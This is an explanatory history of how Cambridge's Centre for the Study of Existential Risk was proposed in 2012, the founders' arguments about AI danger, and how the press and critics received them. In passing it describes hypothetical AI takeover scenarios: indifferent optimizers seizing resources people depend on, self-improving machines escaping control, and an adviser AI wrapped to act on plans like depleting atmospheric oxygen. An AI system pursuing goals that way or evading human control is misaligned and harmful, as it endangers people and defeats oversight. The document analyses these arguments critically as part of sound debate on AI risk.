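# The 2012 launch of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and its warnings about AI

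## How three founders came to propose the centre

On 25 November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced a plan for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which would study whether human technology could wipe out the human species. The proposal came from Huw Price, the university's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy; Martin Rees, a cosmologist, Britain's Astronomer Royal and a past president of the Royal Society; and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had co-founded Skype. *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, the university's announcement, listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence as possible sources of danger, and was mostly about artificial intelligence.

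An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom added the second half of that definition in a 2002 paper, which widened the idea from extinction to anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, dates its beginning as a unified subject to that paper. The Cambridge founders used the term more narrowly. Two months after the announcement, Price (2013) explained in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, a New York Times essay, that they meant, roughly, catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault". That left out asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions, which Price thought were better studied and arguably smaller risks.

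The founders were worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. No such machine existed in 2012. The AI systems of the time were narrow, each limited to a task such as trading shares or recognising faces. The reason for thinking that AGI might be dangerous goes back to a 1960s paper, which the university mentioned at the start of its announcement.

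### Good's argument of 1965

I. J. Good, a Cambridge-trained mathematician and friend of Alan Turing, had worked on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

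By definition, a machine of this kind designs machines better than the best engineers do. The harder step is getting from a machine of ordinary human ability to one far beyond it, and Good wrote only that it seemed "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would be enough. He warned that the paper was speculative and offered no blueprint, though he expected the first such machine to use a large artificial neural network and to learn from reinforcement, rather as a child does.

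In his best-known sentence, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The university quoted the words "last invention" but left out the condition. It also changed "need ever make" to "will ever make", which is gloomier, because Good meant that the machine would do the inventing from then on.

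Good was also somewhat less optimistic than the announcement suggests. It presents him as believing that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine, and his paper does open with that claim. But a few paragraphs later he tried to put a monetary value on the machine, starting from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times that, a "megakeynes", "although the sign is uncertain". It might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or make humans redundant.

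The university also mistakenly said that Good wrote the paper for *New Scientist*. Virginia Tech's library record lists its source as *Advances in Computers*, volume 6, 1965. Good based the paper on talks from October 1962 and January 1963 and finished a first draft in April 1963, so the argument is a little older than the publication date.

### Rees and the even odds

Rees came to the subject through concern about nuclear weapons. As a student he was involved with the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, according to CSER's (2021) account of its first ten years, and in the 1980s he took part in the Pugwash Conferences, the meetings on science and world affairs that Bertrand Russell had helped to start in 1957. In 2003 he published a book on the dangers of the new century, *Our Final Century*, titled *Our Final Hour* in America. Tickell's (2003) review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*,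 quotes what became a famous sentence from the book: "The odds are no better than 50-50 that our present civilisation on earth ..." *Scientists*, a column in the South China Morning Post, quotes the American edition, which differs only in having "our present century" at the end.

The estimate concerns "our present civilisation" and covers every cause together: terrorism, engineered viruses, laboratory accidents, war. Rees gave no separate figure for AI or for extinction. He described the kind of setback he had in mind in an article for Times Higher Education that spring. Long before anyone could build a doomsday machine, he argued, technology would let millions of people cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the time, and the repeated shocks might become so pervasive that society "corrodes and regresses". That would be dreadful, but people would live through it. He also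 warned that technology could foreclose humanity's future altogether.

Readers could easily miss the distinction between a setback to civilization and human extinction. Rees had put a question mark in his title, but it disappeared, and the British edition carried the subtitle *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*. Tickell thought the publishers wanted to frighten readers. By 2012 the website io9 was reporting that Rees gave humanity about a 50% chance of surviving until the next century. When its reporter asked whether he had changed his odds for "humanity's survival", he replied that they were about the same, but he then said he was worried about something later this century that would "significantly set back civilization".

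Beard and Torres correctly report the number as the odds for civilisation. They judge it to have little scientific value but credit it with drawing attention to the subject. Tickell had greater faith in human ingenuity. Civilisation's survival to 2026 is only weak evidence against the number, as simple arithmetic shows.

If the risk is the same every year, a 50% chance of disaster over the 97 years from 2003 to 2100 comes to about 0.7% a year, and the chance of getting through the first 23 years is 0.5 to the power 23/97, or about 85%. For a much more optimistic forecaster, who in 2003 put the chance of disaster by 2100 at only 5%, the chance of reaching 2026 unharmed is 0.95 to the same power, or about 99%, so both forecasters would have expected to get this far. Someone who thought the two forecasts equally likely in 2003 should now weigh them 85 to 99, which gives the 50% forecast a probability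 of roughly 46% and the 5% forecast 54%. Even reaching 2100 unharmed would only move those probabilities to about 34% and 66%.

If anything, assuming a constant risk makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Rees told io9 that the threats were growing, and if most of the danger lies in the later decades, we can learn even less from the years since 2003.

### A taxi in Copenhagen

Tallinn, by contrast, came to the subject through reading. He had a background in physics and had built Skype's backend, and after eBay bought the company he was looking for something to do. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, in 2007 he came across "Staring into the Singularity", an online essay in which the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that human civilisation would end within thirty years with the arrival of superintelligence, AI that surpasses human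 intellect in a broad range of areas. Tallinn wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's more than 1,000 articles and posts, sort them by date and format them for his phone, and he spent most of a year reading them. By the end he was convinced that an intelligence explosion could threaten human existence. He emailed Yudkowsky, talked with him for four hours in a Californian bakery café, and then gave $5,000 to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked.

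In August 2011 Tallinn presented the argument to physicists and philosophers at a conference on the nature of time. Carroll (2011) wrote from Norway in *Time Is Out of Joint* that the conference began there and then crossed the North Sea by boat to Copenhagen. The next day, a listener described Tallinn's talk on the blog Backreaction, in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). Tallinn said he had no doubt that people would create an AI in the near future. He feared that it would wipe humans out once it was superior to them, and he wished that more people would think about the risk.

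The blogger was friendly but unpersuaded. He or she thought AI was much further off than Tallinn believed, because the difficult part was building something that runs as stably as a human body for long enough to learn how the world works. The blogger also thought a really intelligent species would understand that life is precious. Readers replied in the comments with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary factory program that becomes enormously capable while keeping its one original goal, and turns the Earth into paperclip factories. The blogger answered that anything that clever would see the value of diversity. The two sides disagreed about whether intelligence brings decent goals with it, and neither had any evidence from a real machine. The blogger's tone is the most telling part of the exchange for the story of CSER. The blogger conceded that Tallinn had raised a good point, but also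 wrote, "I'm not taking this very seriously."

Price did take it seriously, and he has explained why. That same summer he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn and asked what he was working on. In reply, Tallinn compared his own chances of dying from AI with his chances of dying from cancer or heart disease. Price already knew of the intelligence explosion, but he had never met anyone who found it such a pressing worry, least of all a practical person who had made a career in software. Tallinn's success with Skype was evidence that at least some of the people who worried about AI understood software. That was enough for Price to look at the argument again, although success with Skype is not evidence about AGI itself.

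Price was about to move to Cambridge to take up the chair named after Bertrand Russell, and he reflected that Russell had spent his last years trying to protect humanity from nuclear war. He already knew Rees, whose work on catastrophe dealt mostly with biotechnology. Price thought he might serve as "a kind of catalyst between these two activists", Tallinn and Rees, and invited Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, where Rees was Master.

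### "A bit flakey"

The plan took shape in conversations in spring 2012. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalls telling Rees in one of them that people regarded some of the topics they wanted to study as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said the project mattered because serious risks might be going without attention because of how they sounded. From then on the founders saw the centre as a "reputational counterweight". They would use the standing of Cambridge and of their distinguished supporters to bring neglected risks in from the fringe, and then find out which deserved attention and which could safely be left alone.

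This reflects a worry about false negatives, meaning real dangers that are wrongly dismissed. Science is conservative, which usually does little lasting harm because good ideas tend to win in the end, even if they are ridiculed at first. With an extreme risk, however, disaster may strike before the idea is accepted, whereas studying a danger that turns out not to be real wastes some researchers' time.

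It is a good argument for looking into strange warnings, but it gives no reason to believe any particular one. CSER acknowledged as much in a 2015 grant application, which Price reprints, admitting that far more fringe proposals have come to nothing than have been vindicated. Prestige can also help a bad idea as easily as a good one. Price's favourite example of a field with an unfairly bad reputation was cold fusion, and in 2015 he was writing hopefully about an engineer from Bologna who claimed to have a working reactor, though most physicists did not believe he had one.

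According to CSER, Tallinn later recalled that the founders had three different visions for the centre: close links with the British government, more impact for the topic in the world, and hard academic thinking. He also remembered shortages of money, talent and reputation in 2011. Some years later he told Popular Science that the other risks CSER studied, such as climate change and nuclear war, were "really just gateway drugs" that might draw people towards the problem of superintelligent AI. Rees, who had long been concerned about biological dangers, would probably not have described those other risks that way.

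### From project to proposal

News of the plan was out well before November. Members of Less Wrong, an online forum where many of Yudkowsky's readers gathered, had heard about it in April. By the middle of the year the founders were calling it the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk, and io9 reported that its stated aim was to set up a multidisciplinary centre to study and mitigate existential risks. The first list of advisers included Bostrom, the philosopher David Chalmers, the geneticist George Church, the physicist Max Tegmark and the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener. Rees admitted that many of the risks might be improbable, and would not name the technology that worried him most because it was too early to choose. Bostrom guessed that a successful centre might raise the total effort going into humanity's long-term future "by maybe one fifth", a large claim for one university centre that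 shows how few people were then working on the subject.

In July, Tallinn lectured at the University of Sydney on what he called the "intelligence stairway". CSER's *The Intelligence Stairway* (2012), a short notice of the talk, gives his view that AI's impact had reached a crucial threshold.

The centre was still a proposal when the university made it public on 25 November. The three men had "formed an alliance, aiming to establish CSER", and Price spoke of what they hoped it would become. Popular Science reported that Tallinn would supply close to $200,000 to start it. The proposal drew many headlines about the Terminator. In a Less Wrong thread titled *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), one user noted that the launch would come the following year and that the centre seemed to have published nothing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who then worked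 at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and later became CSER's executive director, replied that this was because it did not yet exist in any practical sense. It had founders but no employees, and the search for seed money was still under way.

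## What the founders claimed about AI in 2012, and their argument

The founders had no staff and no research to cite, so they made their case about AI in articles and interviews. Price and Tallinn gave the fullest version in *Artificial intelligence*, published in August 2012 on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. The university condensed their argument for the November announcement, and Price repeated it in the New York Times in January 2013. Rees wrote a short article for the Guardian, mostly about other dangers.

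### Dates and odds

In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Price said that "this century or next" people "may well" face the moment "when intelligence escapes the constraints of biology". He was slightly firmer with the Independent. *Will machines kill mankind?* (Legge, 2012) quotes him as calling this "a reasonable prediction" for the same period, which ends in 2200, 188 years after the announcement. Price was predicting when machine intelligence would arrive, and he left open whether people would come through it in good shape.

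In The Conversation, Price and Tallinn did mention one earlier date, writing that some trends pointed to the middle of the century. They cited *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, in which Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg suggested that by about then it might be possible to scan a human brain and run a copy of it in software. That is only one route to machine intelligence, and it depends on progress in scanning as well as in computing. Most of the article is about ordinary programs getting better at one task after another, and Price and Tallinn gave no date for that route.

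The founders gave no probability of extinction. Price said that AGI might bring a disastrous "Pandora's box" moment, but that nobody could predict this with certainty. He told the Independent that "we don't know how serious the risks are". He and Tallinn wrote that they knew too little to estimate the risks with much confidence.

Tallinn had been more forthcoming a year earlier. In May and June 2011 he debated with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whether the Singularity Institute was doing useful work. In their published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits, and the chance of AGI within two decades at 10% or more. He did not show how he reached either number. He seems to have left the numbers out when he lectured at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) in February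 2012. According to CSaP, he argued that the risk deserved attention because its probability was unknown but above zero. That is a much weaker argument, since almost anything has a probability above zero.

### Cancer, heart disease and AI

The closest the announcement comes to giving a probability is Tallinn's remark in the Copenhagen taxi, which Price reported second-hand. Price told the university that Tallinn, "in his pessimistic moments", thought he was more likely to die from an accident with AI than from cancer or heart disease. Two months later Price gave a weaker version in the New York Times, writing that Tallinn thought the chance was "as high as" that of heart disease or cancer, and that Tallinn said he was not always so pessimistic. Both times Price was recalling a conversation more than a year old.

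According to the Office for National Statistics' *Deaths Registered in England and Wales* (2013), cancer caused 29% of deaths there in 2012, and circulatory diseases, which include strokes as well as heart disease, caused 28%. Circulatory diseases cause a larger share of deaths in Estonia, Tallinn's home country. The National Institute for Health Development's *The number of deaths continues to decline* (2020) gives 15,198 deaths for 2019, of which 7,678 (51%) were from circulatory diseases and 3,804 (25%) were from cancer.

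Those percentages slightly overstate what Tallinn's remark implies, because someone who dies from AI cannot also die of cancer. Suppose his chance of dying from AI is *p* and cancer causes a share *c* of all other deaths. His chance of dying of cancer is then *c*(1 − *p*). If the two chances are equal, *p* = *c*/(1 + *c*), so a cancer share of 29% gives an AI risk of about 22%.

| If death from AI is as likely as death from... | Using England and Wales, 2012 | Using Estonia, 2019 |
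|---|---|---|
| cancer | 22% | 20% |
| circulatory disease | 22% | 34% |
| either of the two, added together | 36% | 43% |

These figures are rough estimates of what Tallinn believed in his gloomier moods if he said "as high as", or minimums if he said "more likely". They would be somewhat lower if heart disease didn't include strokes.

The remark also implies a period of about 35 years, far shorter than "this century or next". Tallinn was 39 in 2011, and Statistics Estonia's *Number of Survivors and Life Expectancy 2011* puts the remaining life expectancy of an Estonian man that age at 34.46 years, which would take him to about 2046. The remark is hard to reconcile with the low end of his own forecast. A 10% chance of AGI in twenty years, at a steady rate, becomes about 17% in thirty-five, which is below every figure in the table even if AGI were certain to kill him. He had said *at least*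 10%, so he did not contradict himself, but in the taxi he must have been assuming a probability well above that.

Tallinn's personal risk of dying from AI is an upper limit on the chance of human extinction from AI during his lifetime, rather than an estimate of it, since he would die if everyone did. It leaves out anything that might happen afterwards. As a software investor, he is not much more exposed to AI than anyone else, so a one-in-five risk for him does suggest an event that kills people on a huge scale. But a catastrophe could kill half of humanity, Tallinn included, and leave more than three billion survivors.

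### Brains and aeroplanes

The founders' argument starts from the human brain. Human-level intelligence already exists in what Price and Tallinn called "skull-sized boxes", so physics evidently allows it. Price added in the New York Times that the brain is probably not the best design possible. It had to fit through a birth canal, run on something like 1,000 calories a day, and develop by mutation from whatever existed before, constraints that engineers do not face.

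The obvious objection was that AI researchers had repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised, leading to several "AI winters" when funding dried up. Price and Tallinn replied that heavier-than-air flight also had a long record of failure, even though birds showed it was possible. Price also challenged people who doubted AI to say how far up the scale of intelligence a machine could get, such as to the level of a fish or an early mammal. Wherever they drew the line, they would have to name the next thing that biology did and no machine could ever do, and Price wrote that he had no idea what that could be.

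This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AGI is impossible, but it doesn't show how soon AGI could arrive. Physicists in the 1950s knew from the Sun that nuclear fusion was possible, but they could not tell from that when they would have a fusion power station. Price admitted that working out how the brain produces intelligence might be beyond us for the foreseeable future, or that biology might already have reached some fundamental maximum. He then asked whether readers would bet their grandchildren on that, which is a fair question about caution but no reason to think AGI is more likely.

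### The curve and the line

Price and Tallinn argued from two trends that AGI was likely as well as possible. The computing power on a chip was doubling every two years, and narrow AI kept taking over tasks that had once seemed to need a human mind. "A steeply rising curve and a horizontal line seem destined to intersect!" they wrote.

This argument would be strong if computing power were all that machines lacked. Doubling every two years multiplies power by about a thousand in twenty years and by a million in forty, so even someone who had underestimated the gap a thousandfold would be only twenty years out. But the curve shows computing power while the line stands for human ability, and faster chips are not enough to reach that line if nobody knows what program to run on them. Price and Tallinn acknowledged that they did not know exactly what separated human thought from the machine learning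 of the time, or how big the gap was.

They were also generous about what machines could already do, listing driving and the recognition of faces, speech and handwriting among the areas where computers had "trumped human performance". Daniel Wolpert, a Cambridge engineer who studies how the brain controls movement, was more sober in the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *We ask the experts* in July 2013. He said that no machine could identify objects or speech as reliably and flexibly as a person, and that no robot had the dexterity of a five-year-old. He called it "highly ambitious" to expect something close to human creative intelligence within fifty years. His view counts against a date around 2050 but barely weakens a prediction of "this century or next". Wolpert also thought it reasonable to be concerned about a time when robots could design better robots.

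### Programs that write programs

Price and Tallinn agreed that most of narrow AI's successes were useful and harmless, but they worried about one task, programming. They wrote that once computers program better than people do, technology will advance at "the speed of silicon" rather than the speed of human thought, which is what Good called an intelligence explosion.

Tallinn's "intelligence stairway" places the same idea in a longer history. In CSaP's (2012) summary, written to advertise his February lecture, evolution produced humans, who then replaced it as the main force shaping the future, and humans might now produce machines that replace them in that role. This extrapolates from very few earlier steps.

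Karnofsky had disputed this part of the argument in 2011. He wrote that millions of years of evolutionary trial and error had shaped the human ability to predict the world, and that even a much cleverer machine might be unable to improve on it without a similar process. He also doubted that developers would let a machine rewrite itself and act on its own. They could instead build something like Google Maps, which recommends a route and leaves the driving to the user.

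Tallinn answered that human reasoning is a recent and probably rough product of evolution, which selected for the spread of genes rather than clear thought, so there should be easy improvements left to find. He added that programming teams are always looking for talent and would be tempted to set a capable machine to work on its own code. He also did not think the adviser would stay an adviser, since anyone could attach a simple program that repeatedly queried it for the best plan and carried out the answer. He imagined a program that queried it for the data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

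Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed that such an adviser would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Karnofsky thought it overwhelmingly likely that the first AGI would be of this kind, and that its owners would not let it act on its own. Tallinn restated that position as a series of assumptions and put the probability that all of them were true at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. By then they mostly disagreed about how developers would behave, and neither could cite a real example as evidence.

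Price mentioned the intelligence explosion near the beginning of his New York Times article, but his argument does not depend on Tallinn being right about self-improvement. He argued that human intelligence is an accident of biology, that people owe their success to that intelligence, and that technology will probably overcome its biological limits. If so, people will lose their advantage, whether that takes a week or a century.

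### Gorillas

To explain why this might be bad for people, Price and Tallinn cited the view of unnamed "pessimists". In this view, humans value love, happiness and even survival because of an evolutionary history that they share with other animals but not with computer programs. By default, there is no reason to expect a machine to share human values. There is also no reason to expect hostility, which is another animal emotion. The pessimists feared that machines would be as indifferent to people as drivers are to the bugs on the windscreen.

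A machine could do great harm simply by being indifferent to people. In the announcement, Price pointed out that gorillas are going extinct not because people hate them but because people "control the environments in ways that suit us". The machine would not need a survival instinct or grand ambitions. Price's example, which closely resembled the paperclip maximiser, was a "dumb optimizer" that makes IKEA furniture and seizes resources people depend on.

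This also helped Price answer two objections about the nature of minds. Some critics thought computers would always lack something that people have. Price replied that a machine might never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime and could still control the planet better than people do. Others complained that "intelligence" was too vague a word to support predictions. Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist of robots, made a similar point alongside Wolpert in 2013, saying that intelligence has only cultural measures and that each generation redefines what is uniquely human. Price suggested looking at what intelligence does instead of what it is. He argued that humans dominate other species because they are better at controlling their surroundings, and for him the question was whether machines could become better at this than humans.

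Changing the question this way deals with the vagueness but makes the evidence look thinner. Price noted that machines already control things "in some sense", since they drive cars. But driving on roads that people built for cars, or winning at chess and trivia games, is not much evidence that a machine could take resources from people who want to keep them.

A more serious weakness of the gorilla comparison is that gorillas did not design humans, whereas people will design AGI and can try to give it goals they like. AGI will not share our evolutionary history, so it will not have good values automatically, but this does not show how hard they would be to build in. Price and Tallinn did not claim to know. They wrote that developers were still assembling AI "piece by piece", and thought this was perhaps the best reason for optimism, provided that people did the work.

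### The suspicious package

Finally, the founders argued for taking precautions even when nobody knows the odds. Price and Tallinn observed that police send expensive robots to examine suspicious packages, although very few turn out to be bombs. Tallinn compared the founders' work to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even though accidents are rare and a belt occasionally makes an injury worse. Rees preferred the comparison to house insurance. Price later wrote in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

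All three comparisons come from areas where people have plenty of experience. Bomb squads know what bombs look like, engineers have crashed thousands of cars, and insurers have records of fires. Nobody had comparable experience with advanced AI. Tallinn had said that working on AI safety was like trying to defuse a bomb. Dario Amodei, who joined Karnofsky's first call with Tallinn in 2011 and now runs the AI company Anthropic, replied that there might be no bomb, or one that looked quite different from what they imagined, and that the steps they thought would defuse it might be the most likely to set it off. Karnofsky compared the Singularity Institute's research to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

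Tallinn answered that doing nothing would be much worse, but that does not follow if the wrong sort of work could add to the danger. Amodei's objection has much less force against the founders' modest 2012 proposal to invest "a little of our intellectual resources" in finding out which risks were serious. A small chance of losing everything easily justifies a few salaries for that purpose, though any particular safety measure would need better evidence.

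### How far the founders agreed

Price did not claim to be an expert in AI, and wrote that he had not yet seen "a strong case" for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi. He was concerned because he saw no good reason to be confident that people would come through the change safely. Tallinn's claims went much further and were more definite than anything Price wrote. According to CSaP's report of his February lecture, Tallinn said that once a machine could take control of its own destiny, ecological catastrophe was "almost inevitable". He thought AGI would most likely appear by accident, from a bug in somebody's AI program.

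Rees was the founder least worried about AI. Introducing the centre on the American radio programme *On the Media*, he listed nuclear war, bioterror, pandemics, cyberterrorism and climate change before adding that "perhaps computer networks will develop a mind of their own", which might or might not be science fiction. When the presenter asked for his lowest-probability existential risk, he replied, "I hope the runaway computer catastrophe is no probability, but I don't know," according to the WNYC Studios transcript. He spoke more urgently about small groups of ill-intentioned people, who could now do damage around the world.

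He also expected AGI later than Tallinn did. In *We ask the experts* he counted himself among those who "don't buy the idea of a singularity by mid-century", though he thought that later in the century robots might relate to their surroundings as adeptly as people do. He wanted engineers to keep them as "idiot savants", superb at calculation but unable to outwit anyone. He thought robots with superhuman intellect would come "within a few centuries".

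## How the press and critics received the announcement

Most journalists made a runaway computer their main subject, although Rees considered it the most doubtful danger on his list. By 26 November, the day after the announcement, Google News listed 119 sources for the story. A user in the Less Wrong thread *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* went through 16 of the reports. Eight had a picture from the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to exterminate humanity, and eleven mentioned the films in the text. Only New Scientist's report, Coghlan's *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (2012), had neither a *Terminator* picture nor any mention of Arnold Schwarzenegger or HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

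The University of Cambridge had given journalists some encouragement by writing mostly about AI and pointing out that Good went on to advise Stanley Kubrick on *2001*. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was in touch with the founders, said in the Less Wrong thread that they had run a "deliberate and well-orchestrated" media campaign over the previous week.

### Headlines and copies

The Associated Press published Hui's (2012) report, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, on the day of the announcement. Hui opened by asking whether computers could become cleverer than humans and take over the world, but she also reported Price's caveat that nobody knew how serious the risks were or "the time scale". Price told her this uncertainty made it dangerous to dismiss the concerns. The Independent ran much the same text the next day.

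The BBC's coverage was less careful. Its article *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of the Terminator and said the scientists warned against dismissing "a potential robot uprising". Price had spoken of machines "whose interests don't include us", which doesn't imply an uprising. The article also listed the centre's subjects as biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change, omitting AI. The project's website put AI first, in a passage quoted in Dice's *Cambridge University vs. Skynet*.

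Other sites built on the BBC's version. On 26 November, The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) reported that the centre planned "(believe it or not)" to study a robot takeover, "Terminator style". A day later, SiliconANGLE's *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat* (2012) called the BBC's four subjects the "four greatest threats" to humanity, a list that did not include AI even though the article was about killer machines. SiliconANGLE also put the BBC's paraphrase of Price's views on robots in quotation marks, as if the wording were his. The BBC credited Price's words to the French agency AFP, although Hui's AP report contained the same words. Complex's *New Cambridge Research Center Aims to Save Us From Robopocalypse* (2012) presented quotations from the university's announcement as an interview with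 the technology site The Register.

The phrase "four greatest threats" came from the tabloids. The Daily Mail's headline was "'Terminator centre' to open at Cambridge University", followed by "New faculty to study threat to humans from artificial intelligence", though the centre was still a proposal and had no staff. *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012), an agency report in Millennium Post, relayed the Mail's story on 27 November and listed the four threats as AI, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. Fox News listed the same four on 26 November in a story from The Sun, headlined "'Terminator center' to open at Cambridge University". Fox News' print page for that story is dated 22 October 2015, so it can easily be mistaken for later coverage.

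The university did not rank the dangers or mention nuclear war, and neither did the project on its website. The journalists had a basis for mentioning nuclear war, however. Coghlan included it in an article that quoted Rees, and Rees named it first when he listed the risks on American radio.

The Register made the most misleading change, on 26 November. Its article correctly presented Tallinn's comparison of AI with cancer and heart disease as something he "sometimes feels", but its headline presented it as a fact about every reader. The headline began "Cambridge boffins fear 'Pandora's Unboxing' and RISE of the MACHINES" and continued "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer". The Escapist credited The Register in an article titled *What Will Kill You First, Cancer or Robots?*, which gave the answer "Probably Robots".

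Price had used gorillas to illustrate harm without hostility, but Silicon UK still wrote in *Cambridge Centre To Study Prospect Of Robot Apocalypse* that the new technologies could force people to compete for resources and "ultimately war with machines". In Canada, Maclean's ran the headline *Three technophobes join forces to battle the rise of the machines*, although the three included a co-founder of Skype and a past president of the Royal Society.

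### What happened to the date

Hui, the BBC, the Independent and ITPro's Millman all kept both centuries in the phrase "this century or next" rather than shortening it to "this century". Millman's report, *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines*, was accurate apart from its headline.

Several writers changed the meaning in other ways. TechRadar's *Super brains to guard against robot apocalypse* said there was a chance that AI would "annihilate us all within the next two centuries". Price had given roughly that period for the arrival of machine intelligence, not the end of humanity. In New Zealand, *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* (Satherley, 2012) quoted Price correctly but then said that disaster could come "in the next century" if computers became self-aware. Some years later, an interviewer for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded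 some of CSER's research, also described Price as predicting machine intelligence "in the next century", which most people would take to mean the next hundred years.

Fox News and Millennium Post left out Price's date and reported instead that Rees had warned humanity could wipe itself out by 2100. Rees's warning covered every cause, but because the stories were about robots, readers of these two outlets could most easily have concluded that the threat from robots was predicted for this century.

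### The silliness heuristic

Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom in Oxford, collected six of the headlines and tried to explain them in *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on the Uehiro Centre's Oxford ethics blog. He argued that people cannot examine every claim they hear, so they judge from surface features which ones are worth considering. If a claim seems silly, they ignore it or enjoy it as a joke.

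Sandberg described four kinds of silliness. A claim is epistemically silly if it looks absurd, seems very improbable or lacks credible experts. It is practically silly if knowing the answer would change nothing for the listener. It is socially silly if taking it seriously would make the listener look foolish or link them with people of low status. It is politically silly if it has few supporters, offends against something sacred, or seems harmful even to discuss. A serious argument that resembles a silly one is also judged silly.

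Journalists unintentionally encourage this habit. An old university studying wild future dangers makes a good story whether or not anyone believes it. People already associate the Terminator with machines going wrong, even when the researchers have explained they mean something else. Reporters then copy one another, adding a little distortion each time, and form their own idea of the subject from the results. SiliconANGLE's muddled list is an example of this copying.

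Sandberg had no easy solution for researchers. If they described their work blandly enough that popular outlets ignored it, the public and funders would not care about it either. They could talk only to important people, but those people are at least as prone to social and political silliness as everyone else. If they played down whatever sounded radical, they would avoid the unexpected ideas that made the research worth doing and quarrel with colleagues who mentioned them. He thought it was probably best to argue slowly from one sensible proposition to the next, until listeners accepted a conclusion they would once have laughed at. This does not fit into a news story, and he warned that it might take a lifetime.

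The theory explains why people might dismiss a real danger, but people also dismiss a lot of nonsense for the same reasons. Sandberg gave the example of the risk from summoning demons, which nobody should spend money investigating. He thought AI was different because experts disagreed about it and a little research could settle a lot.

A commenter on the post suggested dismissing risks smaller than 1 in 7 billion a year, since they cause less than one expected death a year even if they would kill everybody. People need to be extremely sure of their reasoning to dismiss a risk on that ground. If each argument against the danger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, three independent arguments would all fail one time in a billion, which is still about seven times too often, so it would take four. Hardly anyone who laughed at the Terminator pictures had four such arguments. But the same standard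 would make it very hard to dismiss almost anything, and the commenter admitted that deciding where to stop was the interesting problem.

Price had made a similar point in the announcement, saying that if some of these risks were significant, it was "an additional danger" that their reputation kept them out of serious research. In his New York Times essay, he compared the problem to many people not wearing seat belts in taxis because caution does not seem cool or because buckling up might hurt the driver's feelings.

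### Nearer dangers

Wendy Grossman, a technology writer and the founder of The Skeptic magazine, was glad that somebody was thinking about existential risk. But in *Robot wars*, published in net.wars on 30 November 2012, she complained that everyone had seized on the robots. She thought synthetic biology was "much more immediately dangerous" and found insurers' latest figures on climate change more frightening. She suspected that people instinctively assume that anything that moves by itself is intelligent, and so mistakenly think a robot vacuum cleaner is cleverer than a modern dishwasher.

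According to Voice of Russia, Grossman had just taken part in its radio debate about AI with Bostrom, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing. She reported that nearly everyone agreed there was not enough evidence to predict when machines might be intelligent enough to threaten human existence. This is a fair objection to Tallinn's remark in the taxi, which only makes sense if AGI comes within a few decades. It applies less to Price, whose prediction extended to 2200.

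Grossman saw a real threat in machines that could kill without being especially clever. The week before, Human Rights Watch had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, arguing that they could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Grossman added that keeping a person in charge might not help much, because an operator with only seconds to decide will probably accept whatever the machine suggests. She was right that this danger was closer than AGI and needed no breakthrough. But a weapon can kill many civilians without putting the species at risk, so the subject would have been a poor fit for a centre on existential risk.

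In *The end of the world is nigh* (2012), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, one user complained that the project had no ecologists, although environmental collapse was a threat "we absolutely know" exists. Another replied that climate change already had plenty of researchers, and that a new group would be more useful studying risks that had few. The most popular comment, with 36 votes, imagined the centre as the cast of an adventure series, including a robot dog that begins to show signs of self-awareness. A user who hoped the centre would get its funding received no votes.

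### Objections from researchers

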